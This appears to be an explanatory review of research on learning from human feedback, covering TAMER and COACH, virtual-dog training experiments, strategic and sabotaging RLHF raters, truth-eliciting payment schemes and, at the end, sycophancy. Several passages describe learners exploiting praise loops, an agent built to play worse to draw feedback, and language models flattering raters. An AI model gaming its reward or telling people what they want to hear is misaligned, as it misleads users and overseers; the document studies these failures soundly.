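TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) explains that the agent does not need to add up future rewards, because a person who judges an action has already considered its long-term effects. The agent only has to take the action with the highest predicted reward. In Tetris, for example, it predicts the reward for every place where the falling piece could land and picks the place with the highest prediction.

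If h is the trainer's reward and H(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s, the update in its simplest form is

new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + α(h − old H(s, a))

This is the prediction-error rule described for neurofeedback, without the future rewards. In Tetris, the prediction is a weighted sum of 46 features, such as the number of holes a move would leave. The update adjusts the weights, so praise for one move also raises the prediction for similar moves.

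COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) does not predict rewards. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use the feedback f to change the policy directly:

new θ = old θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback has no effect. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for some actions rarely receiving feedback because the agent rarely tries them.

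COACH is designed for trainers whose feedback matches an action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its current policy. V is the total it can expect if it follows that policy for the first action too, so V is the average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than the agent's average action in that state.

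### Praise that turns into punishment

Suppose a trainer wants a virtual dog to walk to the house. Trampling through the flowerbed is worth 0, a long path around it is worth 4, and a short path is worth 10 (the numbers are invented). The table shows how often the dog chooses each route at three stages of training, and the resulting advantages.

| Stage | Flowerbed | Long path | Short path | V | Advantage of long path | Advantage of short path |
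|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.4 | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Middle | 0% | 90% | 10% | 4.6 | −0.6 | +5.4 |
| Late | 0% | 10% | 90% | 9.4 | −5.4 | +0.6 |

A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage praises the dog for taking the long path early in training and punishes it for taking the same path later, although the path is worth 4 throughout. The trainer gives almost no praise for the short path once the dog takes it regularly.

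Such feedback can make a TAMER agent unlearn a good action. Suppose its predictions start at 0 and α is 0.5. Two rewards of 3.6 raise its prediction for the long path to 2.7, and two rewards of 5.4 then raise the one for the short path to 4.05. The agent takes the short path, and the satisfied trainer gives it +0.6. That lowers the prediction for the short path to about 2.3, below the 2.7 for the long path, so the agent goes back to the long path. With COACH, the same +0.6 would have made the short path slightly more likely.

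MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect with a real robot trained with TAMER. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for staying still, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the reward the robot predicted for staying still.

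The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and used the techniques that COACH was designed to support, so the comparison mainly shows what a skilled trainer can do with COACH.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people give this kind of feedback by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden squares, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dogs behaved this way for two rounds, then all took the detour in the third. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (treats).

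The first step of the detour was the same for everyone, but feedback on it averaged +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −10.8 from those whose dog had been good and −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright. The feedback therefore depended on the dog's earlier behaviour, which TAMER does not allow for.

The feedback fits the advantage less closely. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet these dogs received the harshest average response, though not significantly harsher than the formerly good dogs did. The dogs followed a script, so people who had punished the detour twice saw the dog take it again anyway, which may have led them to punish it more.

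It is also unclear whether people who praised the detour were being strategic. They may have thought the route was poor and praised it to encourage the dog, or they may have sincerely thought it was good compared with what they had just seen. Knox and colleagues provide some evidence from an experiment in which 57 students gave feedback on a Tetris agent. Of these, 27 knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the resulting agents played about equally well. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures.

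The lack of a detected change in feedback suggests that much of it was simply evaluation. If most of it had been strategic, removing the reason to teach should have changed it, as changing people's beliefs about the algorithm did in the music-player experiment. But the analysis covered only how often people responded and how well the agents played, so it could have missed a change in what people praised.

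Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered three schemes that a trainer might use, in which feedback reports an action's immediate reward, whether it was correct, or its advantage. They found that COACH can learn a poor policy under any of these schemes, because it ignores the discount factor and so gives distant rewards too much weight. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three. The proofs assume that the trainer sticks to one scheme, but a person might start by marking each step right or wrong and later respond only to improvements.

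### Rewards as messages

Trainers might think of a reward as an incentive, like a wage, or as a message that an action was correct. The distinction matters when a task takes several steps, but not when someone is teaching a dog to press a single lever.

Suppose a trainer gives a dog +1 for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step back. The trainer clearly means "go forward", but as an incentive this feedback rewards the dog for stepping forward and back repeatedly, because each pair of steps earns +0.5 and leaves the dog where it started. A dog three steps from the house earns 3 by walking straight in, which ends the game. It can also earn 3 by stepping forward and back for 12 steps, and then keep earning more.

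Discounting future rewards does not necessarily solve the problem. With γ = 0.9, a dog one step from the door can enter for +1 or step back and carry on stepping back and forth, which is worth

−0.5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 0.5 + … ≈ 2.1

A dog that maximises reward therefore never goes in. The trainer could fix this by penalising each step back as much as they reward each step forward, or by rewarding only arrival at the house.

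In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used such loops to find out which view trainers take. They asked 39 people to respond to single steps by 24 different dogs, which were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. On their scale, a shock counted as −1, a scolding as −0.5, praise as +0.5 and treats as +1. One six-step loop went along part of the path and back through the garden. People's responses to those six steps summed to +1.20 on average, so a dog that maximised reward would have kept walking the loop.

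In a fuller report, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found that 36 of the 39 had rewarded at least one loop. When asked, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so a belief that a scolding would outweigh the praise does not explain why they rewarded loops.

Trainers might reward every correct step at first and stop once the dog has learned. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train one dog over eight "days". The dog improved according to a script, whatever the trainer did. After two days of perfect performance, the six-step loop still earned a total of +0.67. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days, and the total fell to +0.19, which did not differ significantly from zero. People therefore slowly withdraw rewards from a dog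 that has learned the task.

The most demanding test used learners that responded to the feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained a virtual dog or child. A third of them trained a learner that treated feedback as evidence about which actions were correct, and the rest trained one that maximised reward. Both types learned to stay on the path, but the reward-maximisers often failed to enter the house because they went back for more praise. Their trainers did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps, even though the researchers had told them that a bonus depended on how well the learner later performed alone. Learners that could plan ahead were generally harder to train than those that relied on trial and error, because they were better at exploiting loops that earned repeated praise.

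This is strong evidence that people do not design their rewards as incentives. It is weaker evidence that they use rewards to communicate, since someone can design incentives badly without trying to communicate anything. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 trainers rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, which is consistent with communication. But another 16 rewarded any step that landed on the path, even one away from the house, which neither hypothesis predicted. These trainers may have been rating the dog's position instead of telling it what to do.

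A learner can still benefit from treating rewards as messages. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. If praise were only an incentive, Allen should stop writing this way when the mentor no longer reads his work. Ho and colleagues expect him to continue, because the praise has taught him that clear writing is worthwhile.

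Silence can also be a message, but what it means depends on the trainer. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 online training sessions. In 125, trainers usually rewarded correct actions but let mistakes pass without comment. In 93, they usually responded to both, and in only 6 did they punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. (In the other three, they rarely responded at all.)

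Suppose a trainer of the most common type misjudges 10% of actions, stays silent after 10% of those that seem correct and stays silent after 90% of those that seem wrong. The probability of silence is then

- after a correct action: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%
- after a wrong action: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

Silence is about 4.6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so a learner that knows the trainer's habits should treat it as criticism. If the trainer mostly punished, the learner should treat silence as praise. The trainer in the table above stops praising what the dog has already learned, so silence from that trainer would mean "carry on". Loftin and colleagues built algorithms that infer the trainer's habits during training. In their online studies, these algorithms needed less feedback to learn than algorithms that treated feedback as a number to maximise.

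### Mistaking someone for a teacher

A robot may misjudge whether a trainer is teaching or just doing what is best for themselves. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. They modelled training as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a payoff but only the person knows what earns it. A literal person pursues the payoff, while a pedagogic person chooses actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

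In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk to a goal in order to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person uses the grass half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to make the point. Suppose the robot begins by considering both possibilities equally likely and then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot puts the probability that grass is allowed at

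(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic robot gives it zero probability, because a teacher would have used the grass. If the person was teaching, the literal robot's estimate moves in the right direction but is less certain than it could be. If the person was not teaching and happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan proved that the same ordering holds in any game with a shared payoff. If U is the payoff, with the person listed first, then

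U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot gives the best possible response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because, by definition, a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

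They then tested the four combinations on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points of a learner who would watch them. As the theorem predicts, the robot inferred the rules less accurately when it wrongly assumed teaching than when it wrongly assumed no teaching. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic one. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation harms a robot more if it relies on teaching.

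This seems to favour taking feedback at face value, but the virtual dogs that did so went round in circles. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes that the person teaches in a way that suits a robot that takes feedback literally, and the trainers of the reward-maximising dogs did not, since they kept rewarding the loops. The theorem also assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome, so it does not cover raters with conflicting aims.

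### Agents that draw more feedback

Trainers usually give a lot of feedback at first and much less later, so several researchers looked for ways to keep them involved. Knox and colleagues tried an agent that played worse when feedback became rare. It tracked the recent frequency of feedback with two running totals:

a = 0.2 × old a + (1 if the trainer responded, otherwise 0)

b = 0.2 × old b + 1

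frequency = a / b

If the trainer has responded to every move, a and b both settle at 1.25 and the frequency is 1. After one missed move, a falls to 0.25 while b stays at 1.25, so the frequency drops to 0.2. The agent then becomes more likely to choose a move it considers mediocre or bad.

The experiment began with 79 people. One group trained this agent, and another trained an ordinary agent that always chose the move it considered best. A third group trained agents that played badly as often as those in the first group, but the timing of their bad play depended on someone else's feedback. This comparison was meant to separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play that follows a lapse in feedback.

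Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The ordinary agents learned to play better, even though the researchers tested all the agents with their deliberate bad moves switched off. The reactive agent drew more feedback than the ordinary one only among the 36 people left after the researchers excluded unsuccessful trainers and those paired with them, and that difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1). Selecting people by their agents' performance is risky here because the type of agent also affected performance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that bad behaviour draws feedback, and somewhat better evidence that it harms training.

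Knox and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been punishing trainers for inattention. If so, it was operantly conditioning them, because their feedback would have prevented bad play much as the thumb twitches postponed the hum. The researchers had programmed this behaviour into the agent. A standard TAMER agent could not have discovered it, because such an agent chooses each action only for its immediate reward and so would never choose a worse reward now to get more feedback later. But it could learn to favour any action that draws immediate praise, whether or not the action is good.

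Changing what trainers saw on screen affected them more clearly than changing how the agent played. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) had 51 people train a Tetris agent at home for up to a week. Some saw only the game, while others also saw bars showing either how many lines the agent had cleared in each game or how uncertain it was about each move.

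| Display | Amount of feedback, relative to game only | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 1 | 927 |
| Performance | 1.7 | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 3.9 | 645 |

Both displays significantly increased how much feedback people gave. The people who saw the uncertainty bars gave by far the most, but their agents played worst. The researchers conclude that only the performance display improved the agents. However, neither difference in playing strength was significant (p = 0.27 and 0.24), so chance could explain the ranking.

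How the agent measured uncertainty makes the result plausible, though. A high bar meant that the current position was unlike the three most similar positions in which the trainer had already given feedback. Any feedback reduced the uncertainty, even praise for a terrible move, so a trainer could bring the bars down by pressing either button as often as possible. When Li and colleagues simulated trainers distracted in this way, the agent's uncertainty fell but its play did not improve. The display may have encouraged trainers to aim their feedback at the bars instead of the game, which would be strategic feedback in the sense used for ratings.

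Among people who saw the uncertainty bars, those who scored higher on a test of empathy trained worse agents (a correlation of −0.73). This also fits the explanation above, since they may have wanted to relieve what looked like the agent's confusion. But this was one of 24 correlations in the analysis, and the researchers had predicted the opposite.

Competition seems to have been more useful. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) had 85 people train Tetris agents through Facebook. Some saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of friends and other users, and some also received notifications about their ranking. People who saw the leaderboard trained for longer, gave more feedback and had agents that played better than those of people who did not. Notifications further increased the average training time but did not improve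 the agents. People who pointed at the leaderboard more often also had better agents, but the leaderboard may not have been the cause, since people probably enjoy checking a ranking when they are near the top.

A leaderboard and an uncertainty bar both give trainers a number to improve. The leaderboard's number depended on how well the agent played, so the easiest way for trainers to raise it was to train the agent well.

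### Faces on display

Facial expressions could provide feedback after people tire of pressing buttons, but people can pose them, so they may be easier to manipulate than they seem. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues filmed 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, while they trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. In two of the four conditions, the researchers told participants that the agent would learn from their faces as well as their key presses, with happy expressions counting as rewards and sad ones as punishments. In fact, only the key presses trained the agent, because analysing faces in real time was too difficult.

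People who believed their facial expressions affected the agent exaggerated them. The expressions had no effect on the agent, so the change came from what people believed, as in the music-player experiment. The result also shows that a signal people normally produce without effort can become strategic feedback once they believe someone is using it.

The exaggeration may have been honest. Software could more easily predict from people's faces whether they were pressing the reward or the punishment key, so they were apparently expressing the same judgement more clearly. But the key presses are also feedback signals, so a face that matched them perfectly would reproduce any strategy behind them along with the evaluation. A model trained on posed smiles may also do poorly with the smaller, spontaneous expressions of someone who has forgotten about the camera. In a simulation, Li and colleagues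 showed that an agent could learn from feedback predicted from faces alone, but no agent in the museum did so.

*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016), a shorter report on the same visitors, found that being told to use their faces seemed to make female participants worse trainers, especially girls under 13. The researchers had expected the extra task to impair training, but not only in this group, so the finding needs replication. Competition between trainers in the same room improved the agents (p = 0.035) and made people's faces more expressive, so it could change a facial signal even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

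### Interactive training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work distinguishes a trainer's feedback from an ordinary reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this distinction the central theoretical contribution of research on human trainers. It classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward and COACH as one that guides the policy. It also repeats the finding that the same action may receive different feedback as the learner improves.

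Some current methods still do not account for that finding. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise, an algorithm from 2013 that treats each response as a "right" or "wrong" label on an action. Advise assumes that a trainer labels correctly with a fixed probability C. With no other information, the probability that an action is right is then

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

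where d is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If C is 0.8 and an action has three "right" labels and one "wrong" one, the probability is about 94%. Now suppose the trainer from the table above labels the long path "right" five times early on and "wrong" five times later. The difference is zero and the probability is 50%, so the algorithm learns nothing from ten deliberate and perfectly sensible responses.

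A similar problem can arise when software continues the training after the person has left. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes an earlier framework, GUIDE, in which a person gives continuous feedback while watching an agent. GUIDE adds this feedback to the task's own rewards and also uses it to fit a reward model, which takes over when the person stops. But a model fitted to the whole session combines feedback that the person gave by different standards. In MacGlashan's experiment, the same step received +9.8 from one group and −18.3 from another. With equal amounts of both, a reward model given only the step would predict about −4, a mildly negative value that matches neither group's response.

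*Pref-GUIDE* learns from preferences between behaviours. This can help when the trainer judged both behaviours by the same standard, but not when one judgement was made early in training and the other late.

Another approach gives trainers a better way to express what they mean. Someone who praises a detour may mean that the dog is improving but should turn sooner, which a single number cannot convey. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, in which the trainer picks from a few options to say how the agent should change its action. The trainer does not have to know the best action, and has less need to praise a mediocre one just to point the agent in the right direction.

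Trainers also need to know whether their feedback is working. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from people much more than how people can tell whether their feedback improved the agent. The Tetris experiments suggest that the choice of measure matters, since people who watched the uncertainty bars fall had reason to think they were helping. A more useful display would show the agent's performance before and after each update, measured by something other than the trainer's approval.

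## Raters who misreport their preferences to steer a model

Raters of a chatbot may want different things from it, which gives each of them a reason to misreport their preferences. In contrast, the people who trained virtual dogs all had the same goal, even when their rewards kept the dog out of the house.

Suppose three raters say how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 5 and 6, and the developer uses the mean, 4.33. If the third rater reports 10, the mean rises to 5.67, much closer to the 6 they want. If the developer uses the median, the same lie changes nothing, because the median is 5 either way. The third rater could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from 6.

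When the developer uses the mean, the first rater can exaggerate too. If they report 0, the mean is 5, and nobody can then move it closer to what they want by changing only their own report. A score of 5 is a reasonable compromise, but the developer now has reports of 0, 5 and 10 from people who wanted 2, 5 and 6, and may conclude that users are deeply divided.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when each rater has one favourite point and likes results less the further they are from it. But a rater can still shift the median by voting from extra accounts. If three raters report 2, 5 and 6, the median is 5. If the third rater also reports 6 from two more accounts, the median becomes 6.

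### Lying about one answer to promote another

RLHF usually collects choices between two answers instead of points on a scale, but raters can manipulate these choices too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when developers pool choices from different people, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each alternative.

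Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C. Three prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C, but they falsely claim to prefer C to A.

| Answer | Comparisons won if all are honest | Comparisons won if two lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

The lie makes B the winner, although the two raters compared B honestly with the other answers. A developer who checked only the choices between A and B would still find that A leads by three votes to two. The reward model also gives some credit to C, which everyone thinks is the worst answer. The two raters need some coordination and a good guess about the other votes, since A and B tie if only one of them lies.

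Misreporting can sometimes improve the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them honestly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Users' choices show which answer they prefer but not how much it matters to them. A low-income student who marked down every answer that left out the grant might be misreporting, but could make the chatbot more useful overall.

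### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model the problem with k raters, each of whom receives a fixed set of n comparisons. A rater's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. The developer knows the features but not the weights. Raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with their true weights if they are honest and made-up weights if they are strategic. The software estimates everyone's weights and looks for the policy with the highest average satisfaction.

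One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. Suppose the features are friendliness and thoroughness. Rater 1 cares only about friendliness and rater 2 only about thoroughness, each with a weight of 1.

| Answer | Friendliness | Thoroughness | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the system chooses A. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike thoroughness as much as rater 2 likes it. The two weights then cancel out, so only friendliness counts and the system chooses B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

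Raters can exaggerate the strength of a preference even when they only choose between two answers, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates strength from how consistently they choose. A rater whose satisfaction differs by 0.5 between two answers chooses the better one about 62% of the time. By choosing it 98% of the time, the rater can make the difference look like 4.

In the worst case, a single rater who misreports their preferences can do almost unlimited damage. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about humour. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy. Answer B scores 0.1 for humour and 0.995 for rhyme, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 1. Total reported satisfaction is then 0.99 for A and 0.995 for B, so the system picks B, and true total satisfaction falls from 0.99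 to 0.1.

This example depends on one rater claiming to care ten times as much as anyone else. The 2026 paper *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* supports the idea that the vulnerability comes from raters misreporting how strongly they hold a preference. It shows that, in the setting it studies, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule when raters can change only which answer they choose and not how consistently they choose it. The rule decides each issue separately, so raters can't do what those who preferred B did and lie about one issue to gain on another.

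### The price of a method nobody can manipulate

A developer could block the rhyme trick by giving every rater the same total weight. But Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method (one where raters never gain by misreporting) achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. With ten raters, that worst case is a loss of at least 90%, however much data the developer collects.

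The proof treats answers as candidates in an election. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic, strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two candidates. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice gives an average of 0.99. A method that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, for an average of 0.1. Choosing the rater at random also gives an average of 0.1, because each favourite is worth nothing to the other nine raters. A method limited to two answers may leave out the shared choice.

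Real raters probably agree more than these ten do, and if most of them had the same favourite, following one chosen at random would work well. The theorem also compares strategyproof methods with the best possible policy, but a manipulable method may not reach that policy either if raters lie.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and use a median. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), first finds the weights that best explain each rater's choices and puts a margin of error around them. It then considers every median weight across raters that these margins allow for each feature, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result.

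The main assumption is that the system can adjust each feature independently. If it can, only the sign of each median matters. If the median rater likes thoroughness at all, the system makes its answers as thorough as it can, so exaggerating achieves nothing. The assumption fails for the two answers in the table above, where the friendlier one was less thorough. It would also fail for many real features, since no answer can be both very short and exhaustive.

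Raters keep a small incentive to misreport because the software has to estimate their weights from a limited number of choices. The bound on what they can gain shrinks with √n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons per rater. The comparisons must also be varied enough to cover any policy a lie might bring about. The bound on lost quality contains the term

k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features. To keep this term constant while doubling the number of raters, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total.

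The median also ignores how strongly people feel. The proof that the algorithm approaches the best policy as raters are added assumes that the median weight converges on the average, which is false when preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80% of users give the information a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of +1. The average is +0.12, so including it would be best overall, but the median is −0.1, and adding more raters would not change that.

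### Paying for informative answers

Some raters don't care what the model does and just want to finish the job. If a developer cannot check their answers against the truth, it can pay them based on how their answers relate to other people's.

The simplest scheme pays two raters when they agree. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains why this discourages people from sharing what they know. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture is more likely to be paid for writing just "lynx", because the other rater probably won't know the species.

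Suppose raters find 80% of a chatbot's answers good and 20% bad. When one rater finds an answer bad, there is a 40% chance that another does too, and when one finds it good, there is a 15% chance that another finds it bad. If the developer pays raters for agreeing, a rater who finds an answer bad still has an incentive to call it good, because the other rater will probably call it good.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards a report for how well it predicts another rater's report. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes a version that pays for matching a peer. In the example, a match pays $1 divided by the usual share of that verdict, so matching on "good" pays $1.25 and matching on "bad" pays $5. The table shows what a rater can expect to earn if the peer is honest.

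| Rater's opinion | Says "good" | Says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.85 × $1.25 = $1.06 | 0.15 × $5 = $0.75 |
| Bad | 0.60 × $1.25 = $0.75 | 0.40 × $5 = $2.00 |

Honesty pays best in both rows, and an honest rater earns $1.25 per answer on average. But two raters who always say "bad" match every time and earn $5 per answer without reading anything. Always saying "good" would look less suspicious and takes just as little work, but it pays only $1.25, the same as honesty. Once the others have settled on a fixed answer, the only honest rater earns less or nothing. Under some later schemes, no arrangement among raters pays more than honesty, although in one of them a dishonest arrangement pays the same.

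Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks for two things, as *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) explains. Raters give their own verdict and predict how other people's verdicts will be distributed. They earn one score for an accurate prediction and another, the information score, for a verdict that is more common than people predicted:

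information score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

In the example, raters who find an answer bad predict that 40% of the others will agree, and those who find it good predict that 15% will find it bad. If 40% actually find it bad, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 22%. "Bad" then scores +0.59 and "good" scores −0.21, although most raters said "good". A rater who finds an answer bad can expect "bad" to score higher, because raters who find it good will underestimate how many find it bad.

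Raters can coordinate here too. If everyone says "bad" and predicts that everyone will, their predictions are perfect and their information score is zero. They forgo the information score that honest raters can expect, but they don't have to read what they rate. The guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium also requires infinitely many raters. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a case in which the guarantee fails with three raters.

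Lehmann reviewed more than 25 truth-eliciting schemes and found only sparse, weak evidence that they work, mainly because most are too complicated for participants to understand. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes what seems to be the same experiment, in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. A simpler scheme did better in a forecasting trial with 1,284 people. Participants told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of proven experts made more accurate forecasts than those with no such incentive.

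These schemes also assume that raters care only about money. Someone who wants to steer the model would misreport whenever steering it mattered more to them than the payment. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a weighting system in which truthful raters gain more long-term influence or payment, and a rater with an agenda wants influence. But if a platform judged truthfulness by agreement with other raters, it could silence people with unusual but sincere tastes.

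### What paid raters actually do

The best-documented problems in paid annotation are carelessness and the use of AI. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to interpret the word "they" in example sentences and discarded the work of 23 for inattention or poor quality. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93, more than the $69 they paid local students. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) reports substantial noise in a widely used set of preference data from Anthropic. Removing the choices identified as mislabelled improved the models trained on the data, but this doesn't show why the labels were wrong.

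Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors who train OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for submitting AI-written work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but Cox gives no overall count. Internal rules, which describe AI-detection software as unreliable, forbid reviewers to use it or to tell contractors what made them suspicious. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work completed very quickly.

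Wording and punctuation can't reveal that a rater copied a chatbot if the rater only chooses an option. Ordinary peer prediction doesn't help either, because raters who copy the same chatbot agree with each other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer also have a chatbot label the items, then look for agreement between raters that the chatbot's labels can't explain.

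The score is the rate at which two raters' labels match on the same answer, minus the rate at which they match on different answers. Suppose the chatbot labels 50 answers "good". Two raters who copied it agree on all 50, but their labels for different answers also always match, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two raters who read the answers and both found the same ten bad also agree on all 50, but their labels for different answers match only about 68% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

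In tests on two datasets with simulated cheats, the method identified raters who guessed or copied more robustly than the other methods compared. It is less reliable against someone who reads the answers and then selectively mixes in the chatbot's verdicts. The data supported the method's assumptions when the developer and the cheats used the same model, but a developer can't count on cheats using the same one.

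The rater may not be the person the company hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for annotation platforms, including Outlier and Prolific. The sellers offer access to better-paid work, and AlgorithmWatch does not describe anyone buying accounts to influence a model. But someone trying to influence a model could use these accounts to cast extra votes, and taking the median of the ratings would not prevent this.

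There is much less evidence of deliberate steering. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst output to sabotage the training. They were unsure whether it made much difference, and in a large pool it probably doesn't. If honest raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time and one rater in ten guesses, the better answer is chosen 77% of the time. If one in ten reverses their choices instead, the figure is 74%, which is still a comfortable majority. A saboteur could do more harm in a specialised subject with only a few raters.

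Strategic raters have been studied much more in theory than observed in practice. There appears to be no documented case of paid raters shifting a released model towards their own views by misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls annotators strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but a contractor among thousands may never learn the rule, see the other votes or find out which model their choices trained. Users who expect a system to adapt to them personally have more reason to be strategic, as the music-player experiment found. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with paid RLHF raters, for example by telling some that the developer takes the mean of their ratings and others the median.

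## Language models trained on the approval of raters and users

If raters approve of answers that flatter them or only look correct, a model trained on their approval will learn to produce such answers, even when the raters report their approval honestly. Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better responses.

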